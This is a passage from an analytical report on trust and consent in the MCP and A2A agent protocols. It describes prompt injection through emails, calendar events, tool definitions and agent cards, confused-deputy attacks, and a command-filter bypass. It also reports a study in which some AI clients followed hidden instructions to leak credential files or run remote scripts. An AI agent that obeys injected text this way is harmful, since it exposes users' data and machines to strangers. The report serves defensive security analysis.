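# Trust and Consent Assumptions in Agent Protocol Specifications

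## Hosts, servers, remote agents and the points where one party trusts another

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) are open standards that connect AI agents to other software. An AI agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as searching a mailbox or calling a web service, as well as write text. MCP connects an agent to the tools and data it uses, and A2A connects two agents when one hands work to the other. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), A2A was created because, without a shared standard, developers had to write new integration code for each pair of agents.

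Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to Granados (2026). Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation two months later. IBM merged its own Agent Communication Protocol into A2A that August, and A2A's first stable specification, version 1.0, came out in March 2026. On 17 August 2026, A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that, by the foundation's own count, membership grew from fewer than 40 at its launch in December 2025 to more than 250 by the following August, with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among the main backers.

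Changes to MCP go through written proposals, and a group of Core Maintainers helps decide which of them enter a release. The current revision is named for its date, 2026-07-28. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next revision. The main developer libraries are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

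### The parties and their messages

MCP has three roles. The host is the application the user works in. It runs the language model and controls which servers are connected. The host creates a separate client to communicate with each server. The server is a program, on the user's machine or on the internet, that offers tools and data. Client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a format in which one side sends a function name and arguments and the other returns a result or an error. Since the July 2026 revision, every request has been self-contained and has included its own protocol version and capabilities.

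The host has most of the responsibility. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes it responsible for security policies, user consent and combining what the servers send. The host keeps the full conversation, while a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. Server developers have less to do by design, since the first principle on the same page is that servers should be extremely easy to build. A server can also request information from the user through the host (elicitation) or a completion from the host's model (sampling, which the project deprecated in July 2026).

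A2A has only two roles, the client that delegates a task and the remote agent that takes it on. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) divides the protocol into four objects. An agent card is a document in which an agent states its identity, skills, address and authentication requirements. A task is the unit of work, with an ID and a state. Messages carry text, files or structured data between the two sides, and an artifact is what the task produces. The client sees the remote agent's card and the task's progress, but never the agent's model, tools, memory or plan.

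### One request from start to finish

An employee uses an AI assistant on her work laptop. Her company runs an MCP server, a program that lets the assistant search her email and send messages. She has added a second server herself, a free weather service she found on a public list. She tells the assistant she is meeting a client in Lisbon and asks it to find the meeting date in her email, check the forecast and book a flight.

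Text from both servers reaches the assistant before the employee types anything. The assistant's clients send each server a `tools/list` request, and each server returns its tool definitions. The sample definition in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is for a weather tool, with the name `get_weather`, the description "Get current weather information for a location", and a schema with one required field for a city or zip code. The host puts these definitions into the context, the text that the model reads before it produces its next output. At this point, the employee depends on the host to show her which tools it has connected, and the host's only information about what `get_weather` does comes from the weather server.

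The model reads the employee's request and picks a search tool on the mail server, and the client sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and the search terms. The mail server has to decide whether to open the mailbox. It relies on the client to be acting for the employee and doing something she wanted. The search results come back as text and go into the same context as her request, including text from emails written by people outside the company.

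The weather call is simpler. The client sends "Lisbon", and the server returns a line about temperature and cloud. Nobody checks the forecast. The server's operator also learns the destination and anything else the model included in the argument.

For the flight, the assistant acts as an A2A client. It fetches an agent card from a fixed path, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, on a travel company's domain. The card describes what the company's agent offers and how to log in. The assistant then sends that agent a message with the employee's name, dates and destination. The travel agent opens a task and sets it to "working". It may then pause the task in one of two states, to ask for more information or for further authorization. The task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. In this case it completes, and the artifact is a booking confirmation. The protocol doesn't cover how the travel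 agent produced that result. The agent may well have called its own MCP servers and passed the employee's details to them. The assistant's model summarizes the confirmation, and the employee concludes from the summary that her flight is booked.

### Who relies on whom

Here, trusting a party means acting on what it sends or relying on what it does without checking independently. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that should not automatically believe each other. The employee's request crossed three trust boundaries, one at each of the two servers and one at the travel agent. The table shows who had to trust whom, and whether the messages themselves ("the wire") contain anything that would expose a breach.

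| Party that trusts | Party trusted | What it has to do | Does anything on the wire check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Host | Show which tools it has connected, ask before using them, keep the conversation from servers that do not need it | No. The prompt appears on the user's screen, and a tool call has no standard field for her approval. |
| Host | MCP server, describing its tools | Describe each tool accurately and keep to the description | Form only. The client can check that a schema is valid. |
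| Host | MCP server, running a tool | Return true results and use the arguments for nothing else | Form only, where the tool declares a schema for its output. |
| Language model | Everyone whose text reaches the context | Supply information and leave the instructions to the user | No. |
| MCP server | Client | Act for the user whose credentials it presents, on a request she wanted | In part. Over HTTP, an access token can show whose authority the request carries. Nothing shows what she wanted. |
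| A2A client | Remote agent | Match its card, do the task as asked, guard the data it receives | In part. The client can verify which domain served the card and who signed it, if anyone did. The agent reports its own progress. |
| Remote agent | A2A client | Request only what the person behind it has agreed to | In part. The agent must authenticate the caller. |

On the last row, *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post from the vendor API7, adds that each implementation sets its own rules for what an authenticated caller may do, because only the server has the information about which data and actions are involved.

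### Knowing who sent something, and believing it

Authentication establishes which party is at the other end of a connection. MCP's authentication framework builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one program to act on her account at another without sharing her password. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) recommends the framework for servers that clients reach over HTTP, while servers that run as local processes should take their credentials from the environment. The July 2026 revision tightened several checks, two of which Tabata (2026) describes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*. A client must validate the issuer's name when an authorization response includes it, and the client's credentials stay bound to the authorization server that issued them. These checks make it harder to misuse a credential from one trust relationship in another.

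A valid token gives the mail server good evidence that the request carries the employee's authority, but no evidence that she asked for this particular search.

The gap is wider for the weather server. An encrypted connection can prove that a reply came from the weather service's domain, but not that the reply is true. Servers and clients also attach a name and version to their messages, but each side fills these in for itself and the protocol does not verify them. The specification advises implementers not to base security decisions on them. Servers can also add annotations, which are optional labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations notes that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. Clients must therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The project left each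 client to decide which servers to trust. According to the same post, most clients trust any server that has been installed and make no further distinction. In the example, such a client would trust the free weather service as much as the company's own mail server from the moment the employee added it.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a language model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It works because the model receives the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool results as one body of text, and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from those planted by others. Suppose a stranger emails the employee, and one paragraph of the email tells her assistant to forward her recent correspondence to an outside address. Nothing happens until she asks about Lisbon and the search returns that email.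 If the model then follows the instruction, it can forward the correspondence using the mail server's own sending tool.

The mail server in this example worked correctly. The company runs it, the client has authenticated it, and it returned the right messages. The table therefore lists those who write text separately from the servers that deliver it. The project's annotations post cites a demonstration of the same pattern. Researchers planted the instructions in a Google Calendar event, and an MCP calendar server delivered the event to an agent that could also run code on the user's machine.

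A dishonest party can also write the text into its own messages. The weather service could put it in a tool definition or a forecast. The A2A project warns in *a2a samples*, its collection of example code, that a malicious agent could put it in the description or skills on its agent card, where it could reach the model if a developer builds a prompt from those fields without cleaning them.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that another party induces to misuse it. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to a billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. Prompt injection puts an AI assistant in the compiler's position. A stranger who cannot open an employee's mailbox only needs to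 get instructions to an assistant that can.

Servers can become confused deputies even when no language model is involved. The usual case, according to guidance from the Agentic AI Foundation, is a tool server that uses its own credentials to act for many callers. If a travel company's server opens any booking whose number appears in a request, one customer can read another's itinerary. Having a booking number doesn't prove that the caller owns the booking, so the server has to check ownership on every call.

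The Model Context Protocol (2025) security guidance describes a less obvious version, in which a proxy server connects MCP clients to a third-party service. The proxy presents one fixed identity to that service. A user approves the proxy once, and her browser keeps a cookie that records the approval. An attacker then registers his own client with the proxy and gets the user to open a link. The service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker receives an authorization code without her consent.

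### Open to any publisher

MCP and A2A have open ecosystems, meaning that anyone may publish a server or an agent without a common authority vetting it first. A developer offers a remote agent by putting a card at the fixed path on a domain they control. Clients can also find cards through a registry or in their own configuration, as Ghumare notes, but the protocol does not require anyone to approve a card before it is used. The A2A project advises developers to treat any agent outside their direct control as potentially untrusted, and everything it sends as untrusted input, including its reports on a task's progress.

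Anyone can publish a web page too, and people visit strangers' pages all day, but a browser gives a page few powers over the rest of the user's computer. The weather server's description, by contrast, goes into the same context as the employee's mail, and the model that receives both has tools to send that mail elsewhere.

Many deployments are not open in this sense. A company that connects its assistants only to internal servers, behind its own login, knows who operates each server and can hold that operator accountable. The example mixes the two kinds because users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session.

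### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Both specifications use capitalised words to mark their rules, which are called normative requirements. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification defines these words according to BCP 14, a pair of documents from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* cites the older of the two, RFC 2119. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences. MAY marks something optional.

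The Model Context Protocol chapter on tools uses MUST, SHOULD and MAY. Clients MUST consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. There SHOULD always be a human who can deny a tool call. The tools a server offers MAY change over time. Because human control is only a SHOULD, an assistant that runs every tool without asking can still conform if its developers had a carefully considered reason.

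BCP 14 gives words such as "must" their special meaning only when they are in capitals. A July 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol overview contains the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The "must" is in lower case, so it has its ordinary English meaning, and readers can disagree about whether a host that ignores the sentence still conforms.

A MUST binds only those who want to conform to the specification. Some violations are detectable immediately. For example, if a client leaves the protocol version out of a request, the server has to reject it with an error. But no message shows whether a client treated an annotation as untrusted.

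## What the specifications require and what they leave to implementers

### Consent in the overview

The lower-case "must" on consent dates from MCP's first revision, in November 2024. It appears in the overview with two related sentences: hosts must get the user's consent before exposing their data to a server, and must not transmit resource data (the files and records that servers supply) elsewhere without that consent. The wording is the same in the November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol's *Specification*) and in the Model Context Protocol draft of 14 July 2026, two weeks before the final release.

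After listing these principles, the specification acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". It then says that implementors SHOULD build consent and authorization flows, document the security implications, add access controls, follow best practices and consider privacy. That SHOULD is the only capitalised keyword in the passage. On a strict reading, in which only capitalised keywords are normative, the specification recommends that host developers build a consent flow but does not require them to ask before each tool call.

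The final July 2026 chapter on tools supports the strict reading. In it, the Model Context Protocol project says that applications SHOULD present confirmation prompts and that clients SHOULD show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, so that users can notice data being sent out. The chapter leaves the choice of interface open. If the overview's "must" imposed an absolute duty, it would contradict this chapter, so the word makes more sense as a statement of what the project wants hosts to do.

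The maintainers sometimes write as though every host had a consent flow. Their release-candidate post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes an extension that lets servers supply small interactive interfaces, and states that any action started there takes the same consent path as a direct tool call. If a host runs tool calls without asking the user, it will run these actions without asking too.

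The November 2025 overview of the Model Context Protocol included a principle for hosts that users must approve every sampling request. A June 2026 draft drops that one principle and no longer lists sampling, but the feature remains fully functional during a deprecation window of at least twelve months, according to the protocol's *Key Changes*.

### Where the binding rules are

Most of the capitalized requirements concern authorization, and they apply only to implementations that support it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization OPTIONAL, and even over HTTP, following the chapter is only a SHOULD. A mail server that never asks for a token therefore conforms. Under the chapter's rules, a client MUST name the server for which it wants a token, and the server MUST check that each token it receives was meant for it. If the operator of the weather service takes the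 token that the employee's assistant sent him and tries it on the company's mail server, a mail server that follows these rules must reject it.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also requires clients to use PKCE, a technique that lets a program prove it started the login, and to refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for it. A server that calls another service must use a separate token for that service and must not forward the client's token.

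Two other Model Context Protocol pages contain capitalised requirements. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) covers data that a server sends to a client and later gets back. *Security Best Practices* covers, among other things, clients that install a local server in one click. The project files the second page under tutorials, outside the specification, so a developer could dispute whether its MUSTs count towards conformance.

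| Duty | Who bears it | Strength | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the user's consent before invoking any tool | Host | "must", in lower case | Overview, up to the draft of 14 July 2026 |
| Ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the tool's inputs | Client | SHOULD | Tools |
| Treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server | Client | MUST | Tools |
| Validate tool inputs and sanitize tool outputs | Server | MUST | Tools |
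| Accept only tokens meant for this server | Server | MUST, if it supports authorization | Authorization |
| Protect returned state from tampering where it affects access or business logic | Server | MUST | Multi Round-Trip Requests |
| Show the full command and get approval before a one-click local installation | Client | MUST | Security Best Practices |
| Run local servers in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and the network | Client | SHOULD | Security Best Practices |

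Servers MUST sanitize tool outputs, while clients only SHOULD validate them before passing them to the model. In an open ecosystem, this puts the stronger duty on the wrong party, because a dishonest server will ignore the requirement and the client's user would suffer the harm.

The specifications have added binding rules since 2024, mostly about tokens. The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) required clients to name the target server in token requests. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), guidance from the same month, told proxy servers to get the user's consent separately for each client, which blocks the cookie attack on proxies. The July 2026 revision deprecated the automatic client registration that the attack depends on, but servers may continue to support it.

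The project also tightens some rules in stages. Authorization servers currently SHOULD name themselves in their responses, and the project expects to make this a MUST in a later revision. Until then, a client may proceed if the server neither declares that it will send its name nor sends it. The project has not similarly tightened the rule on consent to ordinary tool calls. The two consent duties that have a MUST apply to single events, when a new client connects through a proxy and when a user installs a local server with one click.

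### Local servers and the project's security policy

A local MCP server usually communicates over stdio (standard input and output). The client starts the server by running a command from the host's configuration, then exchanges messages with it through the server's input and output. If the weather service were a local server, it would run under the employee's account and could read any file she can read, unless the host restricted it. It could do so as soon as it started, without waiting for a tool call, so no confirmation prompt would appear.

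The Model Context Protocol project regards this as intended. Its security policy, SECURITY.md in the specification's repository, sets out a trust model and lists behaviours that do not count as vulnerabilities. The project's summary of the policy names attacks between the two ends of a stdio connection as one of the most common of these behaviours. A malicious server can already execute arbitrary code because it runs on the user's machine, and a malicious client already has full control of the process it started. The official software development kits (SDKs), which most developers build on, therefore do not defend either side against the other.

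If one stdio peer can only crash or stall the other, the project handles the report as an ordinary bug. It treats the report as a security matter if the same code is reachable over a remote connection or if the flaw lets a program escape from a sandbox. Authentication bypasses, token leaks and access to another customer's data are also in scope when they arise from the specification or the official SDKs. Anyone who runs a local server with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation, since the stdio transport "is not a sandbox".

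Vulnerability reporting does not cover Model Context Protocol's example servers. The *Security Policy* for their repository describes them as educational and not ready for production.

The reasoning about stdio is hard to fault once a server is running, because a check inside the SDK would not take away powers that the operating system has already granted. But it doesn't cover who was allowed to choose the command that started the server.

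### The April 2026 dispute over local launch

The security company OX Security published a report on that choice on 15 April 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, OX described a "critical, systemic" vulnerability in the official SDKs for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. An SDK passes the configured command to the operating system, which runs it whether or not the program is an MCP server. If it isn't one, the application gets an error, but only after the command has run.

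OX claimed, based on its own figures, that the flaw could expose more than 200 open-source projects with 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* calls the download count plausible but unverified, and notes that automated builds and mirrors inflate such counts. The count also can't show how many applications let an outsider set the command.

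The demonstrations are better evidence. Hackaday reports that the researchers ran commands remotely on software from Letta, LangFlow and Flowise, and locally in the code editor Windsurf. Flowise had tried to prevent this by allowing only certain commands and stripping special characters. The researchers got past the filter with standard options of `npx`, a program that downloads and runs packages. OX made more than 30 disclosures to individual projects and reported more than ten high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities.

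According to OX, Anthropic confirmed that the behaviour was by design and declined to change the protocol. Anthropic called the stdio execution model a secure default and said that developers were responsible for sanitizing the input. OX replied that leaving this to developers was dangerous, given their record on security.

Others defended the design. Patch Day Alert reports the security company ARMO's argument that stdio is no more dangerous than `git clone` or `npm install`, which also bring a stranger's code onto a developer's machine. The vendor MCPProxy (2026) argues that starting a process means executing a command, so Anthropic could not patch the behaviour without replacing stdio and breaking the hundreds of servers that depend on it. A Hackaday commenter compared MCP to the Apache web server, arguing that nobody would blame HTTP if an administrator configured Apache to wipe a disk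 whenever someone requested a page. Another commenter replied that Apache doesn't ship with such a setup and usually runs with limited permissions.

According to the security firm Cantina, whether there is a vulnerability depends on who can influence the command. If the employee types a command into her own configuration, she gains no power she didn't already have. If a web application lets a visitor fill in the same field, the visitor can run programs on the company's machine. The application has then created a vulnerability, even though the function it uses works as documented. On this view, Anthropic was right about the protocol, and OX was right that several products had made the same serious mistake.

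The Flowise case also undermines the advice to sanitize. A filter that allows `npx` also allows whatever `npx` can fetch, so a list of permitted commands offers little protection. Developers would do better to keep outsiders away from the field and run the resulting process in a sandbox.

The project had acknowledged part of the problem nine months earlier. In *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, Delimarsky (2025) wrote that the specification lacked explicit security requirements for one-click installation, and that attackers could hide commands in server configurations that they spread by link. His proposal, now final, requires the client to show the exact command in full, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for the user to approve it. Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had such dialogs. Delimarsky also noted that users may still approve a malicious command,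 attackers may disguise one, and clients may implement the dialog badly.

The dialog would have done little to protect the web applications in OX's report, because the attacker enters the command there and would approve it. A sandbox would limit the damage in both settings, but sandboxing is still only a SHOULD.

### The case for leaving protections to implementers

Hosts differ too much for one consent rule to fit them all. A chat assistant can ask the user before each call, but a program that sorts invoices overnight has nobody to ask. MCP's authorization chapter provides for clients that act on their own behalf, without a user. These clients could not conform if the specification absolutely required them to ask before every tool call.

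A server also can't verify from a host's message that the user approved a tool call. If MCP added a field to each call for the host to report approval, a host that never asked the user could still fill it in, so the mail server couldn't rely on it. To get its own evidence, a server's side has to run the approval, as happens in OAuth when an authorization server shows the user a consent page in her browser. This accounts for much of the pattern in the table, since a server can reject a token meant for another recipient but can't detect that a host skipped the approval dialog.

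But the argument is weaker than it seems. Clients MUST distrust annotations and MUST display installation commands in full, although no message can reveal whether they do. The project has therefore written binding rules that it can't enforce, and it could write another for destructive tool calls, with an exception for hosts that have no user present.

The MCP project also wants servers to be easy to build, and every added requirement makes that harder, which could slow adoption. MCP's download figures are consistent with the theory that a standard with fewer requirements spreads faster, but they are weak evidence because the largest AI companies also backed the protocol. A2A makes a similar tradeoff by leaving signatures on agent cards optional.

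The drawback of leaving this to implementers is that each developer has to solve the same problem alone. The project acknowledges in its security summary that many MCP vulnerabilities come from patterns that several SDKs implement the same way. SDK maintainers can coordinate their fixes and release them together, but developers of applications built on the SDKs have no such arrangement, so OX had to approach many projects separately.

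Optional protections also tend to go unused. Saleme's *Anthropic says MCP command execution is expected behavior* cites a survey by the security company Astrix, which found that only 8.5 percent of more than 5,200 MCP implementations used OAuth. But under the specification, local servers should not follow its OAuth rules, so the figure is evidence against leaving protections to implementers only to the extent that the surveyed servers were remote.

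Stronger wording would not be enough either. Naming the target server in token requests has been a MUST since June 2025, but WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reports that developers still widely omit both this and the matching check on the server. A safe default in the official SDKs would reach people who never read the specification. The protocol cannot enforce consent, but a default would avoid leaving each application to handle it alone. OX sought something similar when it asked for a fix at the source, although it is hard to say what the default should be for local launch, since any useful command is also a way to run code.

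### Does MCP lack normative security requirements?

Syed (2026) claims in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* that the MCP specification defines no normative security requirements, a stronger claim than most critics make. The document is an Internet-Draft, which any individual may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and its notice says that others should cite it only as work in progress.

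The claim is false as written, and it was already false a year earlier, when the June 2025 revision set rules on tokens using capitalised requirement words. One of Syed's demands, that servers treat all tool-call parameters as untrusted, closely resembles MCP's existing rule that servers MUST validate all tool inputs.

A narrower version of the claim holds, since "Validate all tool inputs" doesn't tell a developer what to check. Syed illustrates the problem with server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that the attacker can't reach directly. If a tool fetches web pages at addresses the model supplies, text injected into the model's context can make it supply the address of an internal service. Checking the domain name first may not prevent this, because the name may resolve to a harmless machine during the check and to an internal one a moment later.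 Syed therefore requires servers to check the IP address when they connect and again after every redirect. The project's best-practices page gives similar advice, but for clients during login and for authorization servers.

Syed cites public reports of this flaw in a page-fetching server from the project's own collection of examples, which the project's policy excludes from vulnerability reporting. The reports show that the flaw occurs in published code, but they don't show how common it is. Syed tested his scanner only on servers built to contain the flaws.

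Another of his rules went out of date within two months, when the July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake. He had wanted servers to refuse tool calls until the handshake was complete, because some servers checked access during the handshake but answered requests that arrived before it.

### What the stateless revision moved

Before July 2026, client and server opened with a handshake, and the server could assign a session ID that tied later requests together. The protocol no longer includes either feature. Callahan, writing for the trade publication Forkast, argues that their removal offloads "the entire burden of state management and security enforcement" onto individual implementations. In a related article, Forkast concludes that security teams can no longer rely on the protocol to enforce boundaries.

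The old sessions did less than both arguments imply. The June 2025 revision required a client to present its authorization with every HTTP request, "even if they are part of the same logical session". A session ID was never a substitute for a token, and servers had to protect the ID from theft. The July revision also added binding checks, such as those on issuers and stored credentials.

Callahan has a point about state. Suppose the employee's assistant calls a booking tool on a travel company's MCP server, and the server needs her seat preference. The server now replies that it needs input and attaches its question and a block of text called `requestState`. The client asks the employee, then repeats the original call with her answer and the same block. The server can resume from the block without having stored anything.

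In between, the client holds the block. If the block records whether the customer has paid, a dishonest client has a reason to edit it. Servers MUST therefore treat the returned block as attacker-controlled. If it affects authorization, access or business logic, they must protect it, for example with a checksum that can be computed only with the server's secret key, and reject any block that fails the check. They SHOULD also tie it to one user, one request and a short period. A client can still reuse a valid block before it expires, so a server that sells a one-time voucher has to record which blocks it has accepted. It therefore still needs some of the storage that the new design lets other servers do without.

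The Agentic AI Foundation notes that implementers still have to choose the encoding, key handling, reuse policy and size limit. Most of this work falls to server developers, who were also responsible for session IDs, but their servers now have to detect forged records instead of keeping secret ones.

To keep state across several tool calls, the server issues a handle, such as a shopping basket ID, which the model includes in later calls. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity (a MUST-level requirement), but checking that the handle belongs to the caller is only a SHOULD. A server without authorization has no caller identity to check against, so anyone who obtains the handle can use the basket until it expires. A handle is also easier to expose than a session ID was, because it sits in the model's context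 alongside text from every other server the employee has connected. The session ID travelled in an HTTP header that the model didn't need to see.

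## The host application's duty to obtain the user's consent

### Four points at which a host should ask

The Model Context Protocol overview requires a host to get the user's consent before exposing the user's data to a server, transmitting resource data elsewhere, or invoking any tool. It does not explicitly require consent before the host connects to a server. The project's architecture page, in a March 2025 copy on uithub (2025), states in general terms that the host controls connection permissions and consent requirements. The only explicit duty to ask before connecting covers local servers that a user installs with one click.

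The table follows the weather lookup from the earlier example. The assistant has already learned from the employee's email that her meeting is in Lisbon.

| Step | What happens | Consent due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee adds the weather server, and the host connects to it. | To connect |
| 2 | The client sends `tools/list` and receives the tool definitions. | None |
| 3 | The model chooses `get_weather` and fills in "Lisbon". | None |
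| 4 | The host can still stop the call. | To invoke the tool, to expose her data, and to pass on data from the mail server |
| 5 | The client sends `tools/call`. | None, as it is now too late to ask |
| 6 | The forecast enters the context, and the model may use it in a call to another server. | To pass data on, before that next call |

Three of the four consents fall at step 4, so one dialog usually has to obtain all three. A dialog that asks only whether to allow `get_weather` obtains the consent to invoke. The employee can judge what data she is sharing only if she also sees the argument, which is why the Model Context Protocol chapter on tools recommends showing a tool's inputs before the call. But she can't tell from the word "Lisbon" that the assistant took it from a client's email. The chapter doesn't recommend telling users where an argument came from, so a host can follow all its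 advice and still leave her unaware that data is moving from one server to another.

The duty to obtain consent before passing data on is also vague. MCP treats resources and tools as distinct features, and a tool result need not contain a resource, so it is unclear whether the text returned by an email search counts as "resource data". It is also unclear whether a language model run by another company counts as "elsewhere". If it does, a host that uses such a model passes the employee's email on as soon as the search returns, before any dialog about the weather.

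### What a server can learn about consent

A `tools/call` request contains a tool name, its arguments and a `_meta` block. The Model Context Protocol specification reserves `_meta` keys for the protocol version, the client's name and capabilities, the logging level, progress reports, subscriptions and request tracing across systems. None records whether the host asked the user, what it displayed or how the user answered. If the user refuses, the host doesn't send the call, so no message records the refusal. Extensions may define further keys, but a consent key would contain only the host's claim that the user consented.

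The reply to an elicitation is the closest thing to a record of consent. For example, a travel server that needs confirmation can return a question, and the client then repeats its call with the value `accept` and the user's answer. The server's question is what the user should have seen, but the reply doesn't show whether the host displayed the question in full or whether a person answered it.

Suppose the company's mail server receives a request to send a message, with a valid token. The request looks the same whether the employee read and approved the message, her host runs every call without asking, or a stranger's email induced the model to send it. If she later denies having sent the message, the mail server's log can show whose token arrived, when, and with what text. Only the host's records could show that she approved it, and the specification merely recommends that clients log tool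 use.

A server therefore has to treat a valid call as authorized without assuming that the user wanted it. It can reduce the harm from unwanted calls by limiting the client's authority in advance. Servers may vary their tool lists according to the permissions in the token, so the mail server could omit its sending tool for clients with read-only permission. For a sensitive action, it could ask the user to confirm on a web page it runs itself. A record signed by the user would be better evidence of consent than the host's report, provided the host couldn't produce the signature alone.

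### Tool annotations as a basis for prompts

A host that asks for consent before every tool call interrupts its user constantly, so most hosts need a rule for when to ask. Tool annotations seem like a natural basis for that rule. The Model Context Protocol maintainers' March 2026 account describes four behavioural hints that a server may set to true or false for each tool.

| Hint | Claim when true | Assumed if the server sets nothing | What a client might do when it is true |
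|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | True | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

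The server makes these claims about itself, so if a host skips the prompt for read-only tools, a dishonest server can avoid the prompt by calling its tool read-only. The host can rely on the label only if it already trusts the server, and then it has less need for the prompt. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this objection when the project first reviewed the proposal, asking how a client could use a flag it knew it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The project compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting clients decide how much weight to give it.

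The cautious defaults strengthen Hosmer's position. A client that follows them already assumes the worst about a tool without annotations, so labelling the tool destructive adds nothing, and a server can only use the hints to make the client less careful. A dishonest server operator therefore has reason to label a tool harmless. Warnings are useful mainly in clients that don't apply the defaults strictly, and the maintainers acknowledge that clients vary in this.

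Even an accurate label can lead a host to skip consent it must obtain. `readOnlyHint` indicates whether a tool changes anything, but two of the host's consent duties concern where data goes. The weather tool is read-only, yet calling it reveals the employee's destination to its operator. A host that auto-approves read-only tools would send the city without asking her.

The maintainers claim only modest benefits for annotations. A host application can use annotations from a trusted server to decide when to show a confirmation, which is their most common use today. Annotations can also be one input to a policy engine, a program that applies rules such as blocking tools that contact outside systems once a session has read private data. But they can't make a model resist prompt injection or stop a server from supplying false information. The maintainers advise anyone who needs a guarantee against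 data theft to use network controls or a sandbox.

Clients make little other use of annotations. According to the same account, no MCP client displayed them in approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest equivalent in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17 percent of its users had enabled. Five proposals for new or related annotations were open at the time, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and data sensitivity. The Model Context Protocol changelog for July 2026 lists no new behavioural hints.

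### Seven clients and a dishonest server

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven clients handle a malicious server. In November 2025 the researchers connected the clients to the server on a local machine and made harmless requests, such as adding two numbers. The server's tool definitions contained four kinds of hidden instructions, which told the model to read credential files and pass on the contents, log the user's other tool calls, display a link with a concealed address, or download and run a script. The researchers graded each attempt as safe, partial or unsafe.

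| Client | Model | Checked definitions | Visibility of parameters | Safe / partial / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | Partial | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | Partial | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | Partial | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partly | Partial | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Partly | High | 3 / 0 / 1 |
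| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | No | Low | 1 / 3 / 0 |
| Cursor | Several, default setting | No | Low | 0 / 0 / 4 |

Five of the seven clients accepted tool definitions without scanning them, and none scanned them systematically. Cline and Anthropic's command-line client displayed tool descriptions on their configuration pages, but users typically didn't see the full description when a tool ran. In Cursor, the user approved what looked like a request to add two numbers, but the call also included the contents of two credential files in an extra parameter, which she could hardly have consented to share.

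Cline's "high" grade for visibility seems too favorable, because Huang and colleagues also report that its approval dialog, like Claude Desktop's, contained every parameter but made users scroll sideways to read long values. Cline was the only client in which they found a comprehensive log that users could read. Cursor and Langflow had none, so their users would struggle to show afterwards what they had or hadn't approved.

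The attack results are weaker evidence about the clients. The researchers write that they used the same model everywhere except in Gemini CLI, but their list of versions shows different models for Cursor and Langflow and a second model for Cline. They also attribute the blocked file-reading attacks in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue to refusals by the model. So their conclusion that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model doesn't follow. A client without checks of its own could lose its protection when its user switches models.

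Their ranking also has problems. They name Claude Desktop and Cline as the most secure clients and credit Cline with consistent security, although Cline ran the remote script. The script test also differed from the others because Cline and Cursor ran the script when explicitly instructed to, which makes it a poor test of whether a server can act without the user's knowledge. The observations about dialogs are more useful here because they don't depend on which model was running, but they describe client versions that are now almost a year old.

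### Default prompts and "always allow" in Claude Code

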